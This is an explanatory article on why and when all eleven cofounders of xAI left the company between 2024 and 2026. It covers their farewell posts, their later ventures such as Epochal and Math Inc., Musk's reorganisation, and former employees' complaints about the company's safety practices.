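# Departures of xAI's cofounders, 2024 to 2026

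## The founding team and the dates on which its members left

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that makes Grok, a chatbot and the family of AI models behind it. Elon Musk, who also runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, launched it on 12 July 2023 with a founding team of eleven other people. All eleven had left by the end of March 2026, eight of them in the final ten weeks.

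Musk helped found OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and left its board in 2018. By 2023 he was often criticising it in public, and xAI was his rival company. He and Jared Birchall, who runs his family office, registered xAI in Nevada in March 2023 (Metz and McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*). In the spring of 2024, when it had around 100 employees, xAI announced a $6 billion funding round at a valuation of $24 billion (Mathews, 2024, *One of the original employees at Elon Musk’s xAI has left*).

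Two acquisitions have changed the company since then. In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network formerly named Twitter, which Musk also controlled. xAI paid in its own shares instead of cash, and the deal valued it at $80 billion. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, also paying in shares. The American Bazaar reports, from documents that CNBC cited, that this deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, which made xAI a fifth of the combined company. xAI's shareholders became SpaceX shareholders four months before SpaceX's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

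xAI was renamed SpaceXAI in July 2026. In October it became SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, after President Donald Trump told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. The last of the cofounders had left months earlier, so most reports of the departures use the name xAI.

### The eleven and their jobs

xAI's website named the team at the launch, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk launches new AI company xAI* reproduced the list: Jimmy Ba, Igor Babuschkin, Zihang Dai, Kyle Kosic, Manuel Kroiss, Ross Nordeen, Toby Pohlen, Christian Szegedy, Yuhuai (Tony) Wu, Greg Yang and Guodong Zhang. Most of them had worked at Google or at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Szegedy had spent nearly thirteen years at Google and Pohlen more than six at DeepMind, according to Beltran (2023), in *xAI org chart*. Yang, a mathematician, came from five years at Microsoft's research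 arm and hoped to work out a "theory of everything" for large neural networks. Kosic came from OpenAI. Nordeen had managed technical programmes at Tesla for nearly four years, and was the only one of the eleven to arrive from another Musk company. He was also the last to leave.

Ba was among the best known of the cofounders in AI. He was an assistant professor on leave from the University of Toronto and had studied under the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In 2014 he and Diederik Kingma published the paper on Adam, a method for adjusting a neural network's parameters as it trains. By the time xAI launched, other papers had cited it 95,460 times, which Metz and McBride described as the most for any paper in AI. Metz and McBride described Zhang as another Toronto academic, who had interned at DeepMind, whereas Beltran describes him as a former DeepMind research scientist with a Toronto doctorate.

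The term "cofounder" is used loosely here. The website presented the eleven as team members. When Beltran checked their LinkedIn profiles four months later, Kroiss and Kosic called themselves cofounders, Pohlen used "founding member", and Dai and Nordeen listed themselves only as technical staff. Mathews called Kosic a founding engineer and one of the first eleven employees. By 2026 the press was calling all eleven cofounders.

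Several cofounders went on to run large parts of xAI, and those who left in early 2026 included the heads of most of the work of building Grok. Wu led the team working on reasoning, which means getting a model to work through a problem in steps, and Ba led research and safety, according to Nolan's *X-odus* (2026). The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) reported that Kroiss ran pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, which uses a mass of text. Zhang oversaw image generation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). Pohlen had led Macrohard, a project to build AI agents that do the work of a software company, Fortune (2026) reported. In November 2025 The Information ranked Wu and Zhang, both of whom Musk had promoted that year, among the most important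 people at xAI, and described Nordeen as Musk's de facto chief of staff.

### The departures

Babuschkin, the chief engineer, left in August 2025. Some of the other ten departure dates are much more certain than others. Yang, Wu, Ba and Zhang each announced their departures on X. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk’s Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026) reported Yang's post on the day he wrote it, and Reuters' *Two co-founders of Elon Musk’s xAI resign, joining exodus* (2026) did much the same for Wu and Ba. The month of Kosic's departure comes from his LinkedIn profile. The dates for the remaining five come from press reports, and those for Kroiss and Nordeen trace back to one outlet, Business Insider. The exact day for Pohlen comes from AI Directory, a website that summarises other outlets' reporting.

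| Cofounder | Earlier employer | Job at xAI | Date of leaving | Source of the date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI | Infrastructure engineer | April 2024 | His LinkedIn profile, via Mathews |
| Christian Szegedy | Google | AI researcher | February 2025 | Press reports by Nolan and The Next Web, month only |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft Research | Mathematician | 20 January 2026 | His own post, via Bloomberg Law |
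| Yuhuai (Tony) Wu | Google | Head of reasoning | 9 or 10 February 2026, by time zone | His own post, via Reuters |
| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto | Head of research and safety | 10 February 2026 (11 February in Europe) | His own post, via Reuters |
| Toby Pohlen | Google DeepMind | Head of Macrohard | 26 February 2026 | A secondary summary by AI Directory |
| Zihang Dai | Google | Technical staff | Week of 9 March 2026 | Press reports, via Fortune |
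| Guodong Zhang | DeepMind | Head of image generation | 12 March 2026 | His own post, via Bloomberg Law |
| Manuel Kroiss | Google and DeepMind | Head of pretraining | March 2026, day uncertain | Business Insider, via The Next Web |
| Ross Nordeen | Tesla | Musk's de facto chief of staff | 27 March 2026 | Business Insider, via The Next Web |

### Where the dates conflict

Some accounts say Kosic left in June 2024, and Nolan says "mid-2024", but April is the better date. The departure became public on 28 June, when Mathews first reported it after finding the April date on Kosic's LinkedIn profile. The profile is the only source for that date. OpenAI confirmed that Kosic had rejoined but would add nothing, and neither Kosic nor xAI replied to questions. His exit would have been awkward for xAI that spring, because the slides it was showing to prospective investors featured him prominently as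 a founding member.

Several outlets give the same month for Szegedy's departure, but some accounts get the order of the early exits wrong. Futurism reports that Babuschkin left in August 2025, "followed by" Kosic and Szegedy, which would date both men's exits more than half a year too late. Nolan, writing on 11 February 2026, counts five departures within the past year and includes Kosic's, although the same sentence dates it to 2024. The five departures in that period were those of Szegedy, Babuschkin, Yang, Wu and Ba, though Szegedy's barely falls within it.

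Yang's date is firm, but his departure was less complete than the others. He was stepping down to recover from Lyme disease and would remain an informal adviser, which The American Bazaar described as scaling back his involvement. Most later counts date his departure to 20 January.

The sources probably disagree about when Wu and Ba left because of time zones. Nolan puts Wu's exit on Monday 9 February, while The Information says he announced it early on Tuesday. The Memphis Flyer, a newspaper in the city where xAI has its main data centre, also says he posted early on Tuesday morning. Memphis is two hours ahead of California, so a post from before two in the morning Memphis time went out on Monday night in California. Ba posted on Tuesday evening Memphis time, and six in the evening there is midnight in London. That would explain why the copy of his post on the technology site Dataconomy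 is dated 11 February.

Pohlen's departure date is the least certain of those given to the day. The chart of the merged companies' executives in *SpaceX and xAI* (Wayt, 2026), updated on 27 February, the day after he supposedly left, still showed him and Zhang taking on bigger roles. It may have been a day out of date. On 16 March, Fortune counted nine of the eleven as gone, including two who had left the week before and two who had left in February. Four had left by the end of January, which accounts for eight. The ninth has to be Pohlen, whom the February figure leaves out. He had therefore left by the middle of March at the latest, and 26 February is a plausible date.

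The March departures are hard to date mainly because the sources give little detail. Zhang announced on Thursday 12 March that he had already left. Business Today's *Amid xAI co-founder exits, Elon Musk poaches key engineers* (2026), published the next day, mentions Dai's exit alongside Zhang's but gives no date for it. Kroiss told people during March that he was leaving, which does not establish his last day at work. The Next Web, in an article published on Saturday 28 March, placed his departure and Nordeen's in that week.

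Nordeen made no announcement. *The cofounder shakeup at xAI is vintage Elon Musk* (Kay, 2026) reports that Nordeen abruptly lost access to the company's systems and disappeared from a group chat with Musk and hundreds of engineers. *All 11 xAI Co-Founders Leave Company After Three Years*, in The Asia Business Daily, notes that the xAI badge also vanished from his X profile. Kay's article came out on 4 April, and its summary says he left "this month". That is an error, because the article's text says "last week" and The Next Web had reported his exit on 28 March.

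### Eleven or twelve founders

When Wu and Ba left, many headlines said that half of xAI's founders had gone. Nolan counted six of the original twelve, and The Information reported half of a "12-person founding team". Both counts included Musk, which the summary on one reprint of Reuters' *xAI Co-Founders Tony Wu, Jimmy Ba Join Exodus* (2026) makes explicit. The six who had left were Kosic, Szegedy, Babuschkin, Yang, Wu and Ba. Without Musk, they were six of eleven, or 55%, and Pohlen, Dai, Zhang, Kroiss and Nordeen were still there.

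Counting either eleven or twelve founders is defensible, but the press confusingly mixed the two. Fortune published Nolan's figure of six of twelve in February, then nine of eleven in March. Nine departures are 82% of eleven founders but would be 75% of twelve. Eleven is more useful for measuring turnover because Musk controlled the company and was unlikely to leave it.

Three cofounders left in the thirty months between the launch and Yang's post, and then eight left in the 66 days from 20 January to 27 March 2026, or about one every eight days. Yang's announcement came 13 days before the SpaceX merger, and the other seven left after it. Wu and Ba left about a week after the deal, just before Musk told staff of a reorganisation on 11 February. Pohlen and Zhang, the two whom Wayt's chart showed in bigger roles after the reorganisation, had both left within about a month of it.

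Some departure dates are uncertain, but not by enough to change whether a cofounder left before or after the merger. It is harder to know when each person decided to leave. Wu wrote that he had resigned that day, but Ba wrote only that it was his last day. That was eight days after the merger, and he may have given notice before the deal closed.

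## What the departing founders said and where they went next

Yang and Szegedy gave the most specific reasons for leaving xAI. Yang had Lyme disease, and Szegedy wanted to work on formal mathematics, in which people write proofs that a computer can check step by step. Wu, Ba and Pohlen thanked Musk in warm farewell posts but said little about why they were leaving. At least five of the ten have since worked for other AI companies, including three who founded one together.

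### Kosic and Szegedy

After about eleven months at xAI, Kosic went back to OpenAI, where he had worked from 2021 until he joined xAI in May 2023. Neither he nor OpenAI explained the move, so it is not clear whether xAI had disappointed him or OpenAI had simply made him a good offer. xAI and OpenAI were on bad terms at the time. Musk had sued OpenAI earlier that year, and dropped the suit in the same month that Mathews broke the news about Kosic. xAI's slides for investors had described Kosic as a reliability engineer and data scientist working on automation and distributed computing, skills that any company training large models needs.

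In 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kosic had moved again, to Project Prometheus, a startup that Amazon founder Jeff Bezos started in 2025 to apply AI to the physical world, including industry. Kosic had been back at OpenAI for at least a year and a half by then, so this second move is weak evidence of why he left xAI.

Szegedy explained his choice in interviews he gave well after leaving in February 2025. By that September he was chief scientist at Morph Labs, according to TWIML AI's podcast interview *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025). He was working on autoformalisation, the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematics into machine-checkable proofs in a language such as Lean.

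Szegedy argued for this work partly on safety grounds. Language models reason informally, so they can make errors and other people can subvert their reasoning, whereas a formal proof either passes the check or fails it. He also thought that checked proofs would make reliable training data, and that models trained on them could surpass human scientists in some specialised fields.

In May 2026 he talked about why he had left xAI for formal mathematics. The Information Bottleneck's *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math* (2026), another podcast interview, introduces him as working at Math Inc., a company that builds autoformalisation software. He wanted a layer of machine-checked logic underneath all AI reasoning, so that people could trust a proof without reading it. He expected the same methods to produce software proved to work, and eventually to help in chemistry and parts of biology. He had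 bet the AI researcher François Chollet that AI would become a superhuman mathematician by 2026.

Szegedy was speaking fifteen months after he left, and he may have described the move in a way that fits his current job. His account is still fairly believable, because his interest in the subject is older than xAI. He had worked on formal reasoning at Google, according to the podcast *Chris Szegedy on Co-Founding xAI with Elon Musk*. But the timing of his exit is harder to explain, because he already had this interest when he helped launch xAI in 2023. At some point he must have decided that another company was a better place to pursue it. His May interview also covered how xAI balanced its long-term vision with demonstrations for investors, but the hosts' summary does not connect this with his exit.

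Math Inc. has since become one of the better-known companies in the field. Its system, Gauss, helped finish a computer-checked version of Maryna Viazovska's 2016 proof of how densely identical spheres can fill eight-dimensional space. Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan started a project to translate the proof into Lean in March 2024. They finished in February 2026, with Gauss doing the final stages, according to *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026).

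Math Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) puts the time saved at six months, the project team's own estimate of how much longer they would have needed with existing tools. Gauss then formalised the 24-dimensional case in two weeks. Auguste Poiroux, who worked on both proofs, told Scientific American that the system received only the research paper for the second proof and produced around 120,000 lines of Lean.

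Szegedy's position at Math Inc. is less clear. The podcast that mentions his work at Google calls him the company's founder. But Dahme, in *Why We Invested in Math Inc*, names Jesse Han as chief executive and mentions the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman, but not Szegedy. Dahme was writing for Hack VC, an investor in the company, and had good reason to mention a well-known AI researcher. The omission does not show that Szegedy has left, since Dahme does not name most of the team, but he may not be running the company.

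Dahme also gives Gauss too much credit, saying it achieved both sphere-packing results with "no humans in the loop", although people had worked on the eight-dimensional one for nearly two years. The article is more useful on Math Inc.'s business. The company hopes to sell proofs that software does what its designers intended, for uses such as power grids and financial settlement, and has done some early work with DARPA, the US military's research agency.

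### The farewells of Yang, Wu, Ba and Pohlen

Yang wrote in his post that he had probably caught Lyme disease long before but had not noticed the symptoms "until I pushed myself hard building xAI and weakened my immune system", as Bloomberg Law quoted him.

When Wu resigned in February, he wrote, "It's time for my next chapter," according to Business Chief's *Elon Musk's xAI*, and added that "a small team armed with AIs can move mountains". Reuters noted that neither he nor Ba had said in their posts why they were resigning. Wu's second remark sounds as if he wanted to start or join a small company, which would fit a reasoning researcher who had seen how much work AI models could take over from people, but he presented it as a comment on the times.

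Wu also thanked Musk for his support and recalled "all those battles we have fought together". The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) infers from these thanks that his exit probably had nothing to do with the controversies around the company. In the most recent one, xAI let users create fake nude images for weeks and stopped only under pressure from the authorities. The inference is weak, because a person can be grateful to an employer and still be tired of its scandals, and few people would mention them in a farewell to colleagues.

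Ba's post was longer and odder. He was grateful "to have helped cofound at the start", thanked Musk for bringing the team together, and called the people there the real treasures. He promised to stay close "as a friend of the team", then wrote, "It's time to recalibrate my gradient on the big picture." He seems to have meant that he wanted to step back and reconsider his direction. The wording is a joke about his field, where the gradient shows which way to adjust a neural network's parameters during training. Adam, the method that made Ba famous, uses the gradient to make those adjustments.

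He also predicted that recursive self-improvement loops, in which AI systems improve themselves, would "likely go live" within twelve months, or by February 2027. He expected 2026 to be "insane" and probably the most consequential year yet for the future of humanity. The Decoder reports that he described xAI's mission as moving humanity up the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they can use.

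It is unclear what this forecast had to do with his leaving. Someone who thought AI was about to improve itself might well want to stay at a company with as much computing power as xAI, but the belief could also make a head of research and safety want time to think, or want to work on the problem elsewhere. Ba did not say that safety worried him, so his post should not be read as a warning. He also did not mention the tensions over the performance of xAI's models that the Financial Times reported as the background to his exit. He did not immediately reply when Reuters asked him about that report.

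News outlets do not seem to have reported a new job for Ba. This is weak evidence that he has none, because he had been on leave from the University of Toronto, and a professor's return to teaching rarely makes the news.

Pohlen also announced his exit on X, and Business Today quoted much of what he wrote. The article dates Yang's January departure to "last month", which supports a late February date for Pohlen's. Pohlen summed up his time at xAI as "three years, thousands of PRs, and a million jokes" (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program's code). He thanked Musk for taking him on and said he had learnt more than he could have imagined about execution, speed and perfectionism in products.

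He planned to sleep for more than eight hours, write down what he had learnt, and then think about what to do next. He announced no new role. If this is accurate, he left without another job to go to, which makes it less likely that a rival had hired him away. He also complimented his colleagues, telling them that "no one burns the midnight oil better". Like Yang's post, this suggests very long hours, though neither man complained about them.

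The founders wrote these posts themselves at the time, so the posts are good evidence of when people left but much weaker evidence of why. The founders were writing on X, which xAI owned, about Elon Musk, who is known for quarrelling in public. Any of them who still held xAI shares also had a stake in SpaceX's coming IPO. They also had professional reasons to be polite, because anyone who starts a company may want to hire former colleagues, as Zhang, Dai and Kroiss have done.

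The farewell posts are also a biased sample, because people who leave on bad terms are less likely to write one, so they probably make the exits look friendlier than they were on average. Nordeen, whose exit was abrupt, wrote none, and it would be wrong to assume that a post from him would have resembled Pohlen's.

### The March departures and Epochal

Zhang, Dai and Kroiss left xAI in March, and on 24 November 2026 they launched Epochal, a startup that aims to teach AI to forecast events. Zhang is its chief executive, according to *Three xAI Co-Founders Launch Epochal With $100 Million* (Faisal, 2026). Its staff includes former employees of xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

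Zhang has put $100 million of his own money into the company, according to an unnamed source cited by Bloomberg (Kommersant, *Выходцы из xAI Илона Маска запустили ИИ-стартап для предсказания будущего*, 2026). Epochal's representative declined to discuss funding, and the company has not named any other investors.

Epochal argues that every decision is fundamentally a forecast, so an AI that predicted events better than people do would change almost every industry. Such an AI is hard to train. If a model practises on questions about the future, its developers have to wait weeks or years to find out whether it was right. Questions about the past have known answers, but those answers are all over the web, so the model may not have to predict them.

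The company's first product, Time Portal, is meant to get round this. Suppose a developer wants an AI agent to forecast, as of 1 June 2016, whether Britain will vote later that month to leave the European Union. An ordinary web search would reveal the result, so Time Portal lets the agent search the web as it stood on that date. The developer can mark the forecast at once. Faisal compares this to backtesting, in which traders test a strategy on old market data before risking money on it.

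Epochal says that the archive holds more than a trillion pages from the past 30 years and is accurate to the minute for busy sites. The agent works inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computer whose clock, software and downloads all match the chosen date, so nothing on the machine reveals the real date. Constantin (2026) reports these details in *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future* and adds that Epochal has not explained how it gathered the pages or whether it has licences for them. Developers can try a limited version for free.

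To check that the replay is faithful, Epochal ran forecasting agents on 347 live questions from Kalshi and Polymarket, prediction markets where people bet on future events. Weeks later, it ran agents on the same questions through Time Portal, set back to the original dates. The two sets of forecasts rose and fell together closely, with a correlation of 0.98 out of a maximum of 1.

This is good evidence that Time Portal was not leaking much. If the agents had been able to see how events turned out, many of their forecasts would have moved towards the right answers and matched the originals less closely. The correlation doesn't measure how good the forecasts were, because agents that repeated badly wrong forecasts would also score close to 1.

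Epochal ran the test on its own product, and the test has other limits. It covered only the recent past, and a web archive from a few weeks ago is probably much more complete than one from 2003. It also could not reveal much about a harder problem, the information a model retains from its training. A model trained on text from after June 2016 can draw on the result of Britain's EU referendum even if its search tool hides it. That would matter little for questions that were still open a few weeks before the test, but it could matter a great deal for most of the 30 years that the archive covers.

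Zhang, Dai and Kroiss started Epochal together after leaving xAI, so they evidently still wanted to work with one another. They had left in the same month and may well have discussed the company beforehand. But 林 (2026), in *前xAI創始成員成立新創 推「時光入口」助AI模擬歷史預測未來*, reports that Epochal built Time Portal in 90 days. If the work finished shortly before the launch, it started in late August, about five months after the three left xAI, which was long enough to have the idea from scratch. Founders who raise money from investors often leave pitches and filings that help to date their plans, but if Zhang paid for everything himself, there may be no such records.

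## What Musk and unnamed insiders said about the causes

Musk said that xAI had outgrown some of its early staff, and that reorganising the company had meant parting with a few of them. Insiders who spoke to journalists anonymously said that the company was behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the effort to catch up had worn employees down. Within a month, Musk had accepted part of this account. Very little of the evidence from either side concerns why a particular cofounder left, though Zhang is the main exception.

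### Musk's explanations

Musk first addressed the departures at a staff meeting in the week that Wu and Ba left. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) dates the meeting to Wednesday 11 February, but it probably took place the evening before, because the New York Times listened to it on Tuesday evening, according to the copy of its report in ABS News Service's *Elon Musk Floats Plan for Moon-Based A.I. Satellite Factory* (2026). Musk then posted a 45-minute recording on X, which would explain Bloomberg's later date. If the meeting was on Tuesday, he spoke to staff the same evening that Ba announced his exit.

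Musk divided xAI into four teams. One would work on the Grok chatbot and its voice product, one on coding, one on Imagine, which generates pictures and video, and one on Macrohard. He gave speed as the reason, telling staff, "What matters is velocity and acceleration," and arguing that whichever company moves fastest will lead. He also said that xAI was already moving faster than its competitors, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Unveils xAI Overhaul, Lunar AI Ambitions*.

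Three of the remaining cofounders got important jobs in the new structure. Pohlen would lead Macrohard. According to the investment app Longport, Zhang would run coding with Kroiss, run image generation, and oversee the leadership of X. Longport is a weak source on xAI's internal affairs, but its report fits Wayt's chart of the company's executives.

Musk said much less about the people who had left. He told the meeting that some people are "better suited for the early stages of a company" than for the later ones, as worded in Newser's *Musk Responds to a Mass Exodus at xAI*. He thanked those who had left and said xAI's future did not depend on them, but did not directly discuss Wu or Ba, according to the report excerpted in Briefly's *Elon Musk holds xAI all-hands meeting after a wave of staff departures*.

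Musk also wrote on X that a company growing as fast as xAI had to change its structure, and that this had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". *Elon Musk reorgs xAI amid talent X-odus* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes him as saying the aim was to "improve speed of execution".

Musk did not say whom he meant by "some people". Most outlets printed the remark next to Wu's and Ba's names, which can make it look like a claim that he had dismissed them. But Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) counted at least six other researchers who had left in the same few weeks. The remark about early stages also fits Wu less well, because Musk had promoted Wu in 2025.

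In March, Musk gave a different explanation. On the day Zhang announced his exit, Musk posted that xAI was "not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. He added that Tesla had gone through something similar (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*). That week he also told a conference that Grok was "currently behind in coding" (The Next Web, *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again*). He hoped to close the gap by the middle of 2026.

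Musk's February and March explanations are hard to reconcile. In February, he said that the people who had left were good at the early work but the company had moved past them. His March explanation was that the early work had gone wrong. He may have had different people in mind each time, but he named nobody. He had also run xAI from the start, so the March post reads partly as an admission about his own management.

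By August, Musk was reportedly blunter still. After SpaceX bought Cursor, a startup that makes an AI tool for programmers, for $60 billion, he reportedly told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind", whereas Tesla and SpaceX dominated their industries. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) takes this from The Information, which relied on five unnamed insiders, so it is less certain than Musk's own posts. But it agrees with what he said publicly in March, and SpaceX probably would not have paid $60 billion for Cursor if it had been happy with its own coding product.

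### Ba, Wu and Zhang

The Financial Times linked Ba's exit to tensions within the technical team over demands for better models. Reuters repeated this but credited the Financial Times, so it isn't independent confirmation. Oreskovic's article also mentions internal tensions, over the pace of product development, but likewise as something others had reported.

Musk's later remarks about falling behind make the tensions easy to believe. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, also citing the Financial Times, adds that some employees complained of unrealistic expectations about technical progress. It is unclear which side Ba was on. As head of research, he could have been pressing his team for better models, telling Musk that the demands were unreasonable, or both. It is also unclear whether he left because of the tensions.

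The most specific claim about Wu's departure comes from Business Insider, which reported that Zhang had taken over parts of Wu's organisation weeks before Wu left. If this is right, Wu may have resigned because his job had shrunk, but he may equally have decided to leave earlier and handed over those teams in preparation. Wu's farewell post did not mention a change in his role.

The evidence about Zhang is much better. *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports* (Babu, 2026) summarises a Financial Times story from 13 March that cites two people familiar with the decision. According to the story, Zhang told colleagues that he was leaving after he took the blame for problems with the coding product and Musk relieved him of his main duties. SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters. Zhang had confirmed the day before that he was leaving, but Babu does not report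 him giving his own reasons.

Nobody has confirmed on the record that Musk blamed Zhang, but other facts are consistent with it. Musk had said publicly that Grok was behind in coding, and, if Longport is right, Zhang was one of the two people running that work. On the day Zhang announced his exit, xAI brought in Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from Cursor, who would both report directly to Musk, according to The Decoder. Companies rarely recruit two senior people in a day, so Musk had probably been planning to change coding's leadership for at least a few weeks.

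If Zhang took charge of coding in the February reorganisation, he had only about a month to fix a product that was already behind. Kroiss shared the job and stayed slightly longer. Babu doesn't say in the summary that anyone blamed him.

Babu's headline describes Musk as "ousting" founders, which is a bit too simple even for Zhang's departure. Taking away someone's main duties strongly hints that he should go, but he still decides whether to leave. The word "ousting" has even less support in Dai's case, because Babu gives no details of how or why Dai left.

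### The March assessments and Macrohard

In March, Musk brought in managers from SpaceX and Tesla to audit xAI's staff. The Financial Times called them "fixers" and reported that they dismissed several employees whose work they considered inadequate. The Next Web credits its similar account to both the Financial Times and CNBC, so the two may have reported the story independently, but The Next Web does not specify what each found. Neither Babu nor The Next Web reports that the managers assessed any of the cofounders.

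The audits affected the staff who remained, who complained to the Financial Times that the upheaval was damaging morale and holding xAI back. Researchers were also leaving because Musk's "extremely hardcore" demands had burnt them out, or because rivals had made them better offers. xAI's recruiters were going back to candidates the company had rejected, often offering more money. Musk confirmed part of this on X, where he apologised to the "many talented people" xAI had turned down and said he would contact the promising ones.

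At the February meeting, Musk said that Macrohard would digitally emulate entire companies, and Pohlen suggested that AI should one day design whole rocket engines. Pohlen left about two weeks later. By mid-March xAI had reportedly paused the project, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, who calls it the company's biggest AI bet. xAI did not immediately reply to a request for comment.

Quiroz-Gutierrez blames the pause on the loss of staff. This is plausible, since the pause came after Pohlen, the project's leader, had left. But the decision to pause may have come before he left. If Pohlen had learnt in late February that Musk was losing interest in Macrohard, he would have had a good reason to leave, and he would not have said so in a polite farewell post. Either way, one of Musk's four new teams had stalled about a month after he announced it.

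### Former employees on safety

Ba's job covered safety as well as research, so complaints about xAI's safety work are partly complaints about his department. The best-known ones appeared in The Verge three days after he left. Field (2026), in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, interviewed two anonymous former employees. The first, who had left earlier in 2026 and feared retaliation, said that many colleagues were disillusioned by xAI's focus on sexual content and its disregard for safety, and that "Safety is a dead org at xAI."

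He said xAI had let its safety team go, and little review of the models remained beyond basic filters for things like child sexual abuse material. The second man said there was "zero safety whatsoever" in either the image model or the chatbot. Engineers released their changes to users immediately, and for a long time no person reviewed them first. He blamed Musk, saying Musk wanted a "more unhinged" model because he saw safety as a kind of censorship.

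The claim is stronger because two sources agree on it, and Field notes that The Washington Post had also reported on xAI's lack of focus on safety that month. Field also found no safety team on the organisation chart that Musk published. This fits the first man's account but doesn't prove it, because a company can put safety staff inside its product teams. Field's article includes no reply from xAI to these claims.

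Both men also complained at length that xAI followed other companies. The first said that it worked fast but was "stuck in the catch-up phase" and never made a big advance over its rivals. He added that its leaders disagreed about which features to prioritise, and that their infighting sometimes stalled progress. The second said the company took almost no risks and would only try what others had already done.

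The Decoder's headline, *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns and frustration*, overstates this evidence. Field's sources described why they and their colleagues were unhappy, but they did not say that Wu, Ba or any other cofounder had left over safety.

In June, a lawsuit made that even less likely in Ba's case. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who had just become president of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, sued xAI and SpaceX for retaliation and wrongful discharge. Kim joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position. He claims that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Ba, Kim's supervisor, ignored Musk's instructions and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted. According to the complaint, as described in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Ba fired Kim in September 2025, shortly before Kim was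 due to present on safety to the company's leaders.

Kim gave his name and made his claims in court, which makes them more credible. But they are one side of a dispute over money, and his case looks stronger if he was carrying out Musk's wishes when Ba fired him. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) covers the same complaint, so it does not confirm the allegations. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters, and its report, which Claims Journal carried, includes no comment from Ba.

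Kim and Field's second source both say that xAI neglected safety, but they blame different people. Both could be partly right. Musk may have asked for safety testing while also demanding a less restricted model and faster releases, leaving Ba to choose between them. But if Kim is right about Ba, then Ba is unlikely to have resigned five months later because xAI cared too little about safety.

### Who chose the departures

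Musk and the insiders agree that xAI was reorganising under pressure to catch up, and they roughly agree that it was working quickly. Musk boasted in February that xAI was moving faster than anyone, and Field's first source said it was "iterating really fast" without getting ahead.

Musk and the insiders disagreed about who decided that people should leave. Musk presented at least some of the exits as his choice, while insiders described people who had had enough. Vahid Kazemi, a former researcher who spoke on the record, told NBC that he quit just before the SpaceX merger, citing 12-hour days and AI labs that were all "building the exact same thing". He also thought the deal had made some colleagues reconsider, since a small AI company can grow faster than a huge space company.

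The merger may have made leaving easier as well. Field points out that employees with shares now had more money to pursue their own ideas. Zhang may have funded Epochal this way, although the source of his money is not public.

Musk's February explanation fits the cofounders who left after he gave it least well. He had just put Pohlen in charge of Macrohard and given Zhang and Kroiss large parts of the company, so he can hardly have thought that they suited only its early days. All three had left by the end of March. Musk seems to have decided on Zhang's exit, and also on Nordeen's, given how abruptly Nordeen lost access to xAI's systems. But he seems to have made these decisions in March, after his first plan had run into trouble.

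Neither version does much to explain the earlier exits. Kosic left while xAI was still in the early stage Musk described, and Szegedy left a year before the reorganisation. According to a Wall Street Journal report from September 2025, summarised by Il Sole 24 Ore, some executives were angry with Musk's closest advisers over what they saw as poor management, and worried about xAI's finances. This is the closest thing to an insider account of that period. The report came out a month after Babuschkin left and seven months after Szegedy did, so it may help explain Babuschkin's exit but is a poor guide to Szegedy's.

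## How the press judged the turnover and what happened afterwards

In February and March 2026, several journalists and analysts warned that the departures could hurt SpaceX's IPO or leave Grok further behind its rivals. The IPO went ahead in June and was the largest ever, and by August Grok was close to the best models. These outcomes don't show that the departures were harmless, because SpaceX's share price depended on much more than xAI, and Grok caught up with help from Cursor, which cost SpaceX $60 billion.

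### Warnings about the IPO and Grok

The day after Ba announced his exit, Nolan warned that further departures could complicate the IPO and scare off investors. AI researchers often change jobs, but she thought the number leaving xAI was unusual. The company had also lost its general counsel, chief financial officer and head of product engineering within a year. Small (2026) wrote in *Half of Elon Musk’s xAI Founding Team Has Now Left the Company* that the IPO could easily suffer if Grok could not keep up with the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

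The warnings grew stronger once all eleven had gone. The Next Web called the departures "not ordinary startup attrition". Charles Elson, an expert on corporate governance, told Kay that founders who leave at such a moment either want to cash out, which suggests they think the company is overpriced, or have lost faith in its management. Paul Nary, who studies mergers at the University of Pennsylvania, said the top AI researchers were probably the most valuable part of xAI, and that companies usually take steps to keep such people before an IPO.

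Elson's two explanations don't explain several of the eleven departures. Yang was ill, Szegedy had left a year earlier to work on mathematics, and Musk seems to have pushed out Zhang and Nordeen. People can also quit a job and keep their shares, so leaving doesn't show that they think the shares are overpriced. Elson did consider that Musk might have fired some of them, but thought that greater control for Musk would not make up for the lost talent.

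Nary's point is harder to answer because the damage from the exits depends on how much the founders knew that nobody else at xAI did, and outsiders can't measure that. By 2026 hundreds of other engineers worked there, so the company probably depended less on its founders than it had in 2023.

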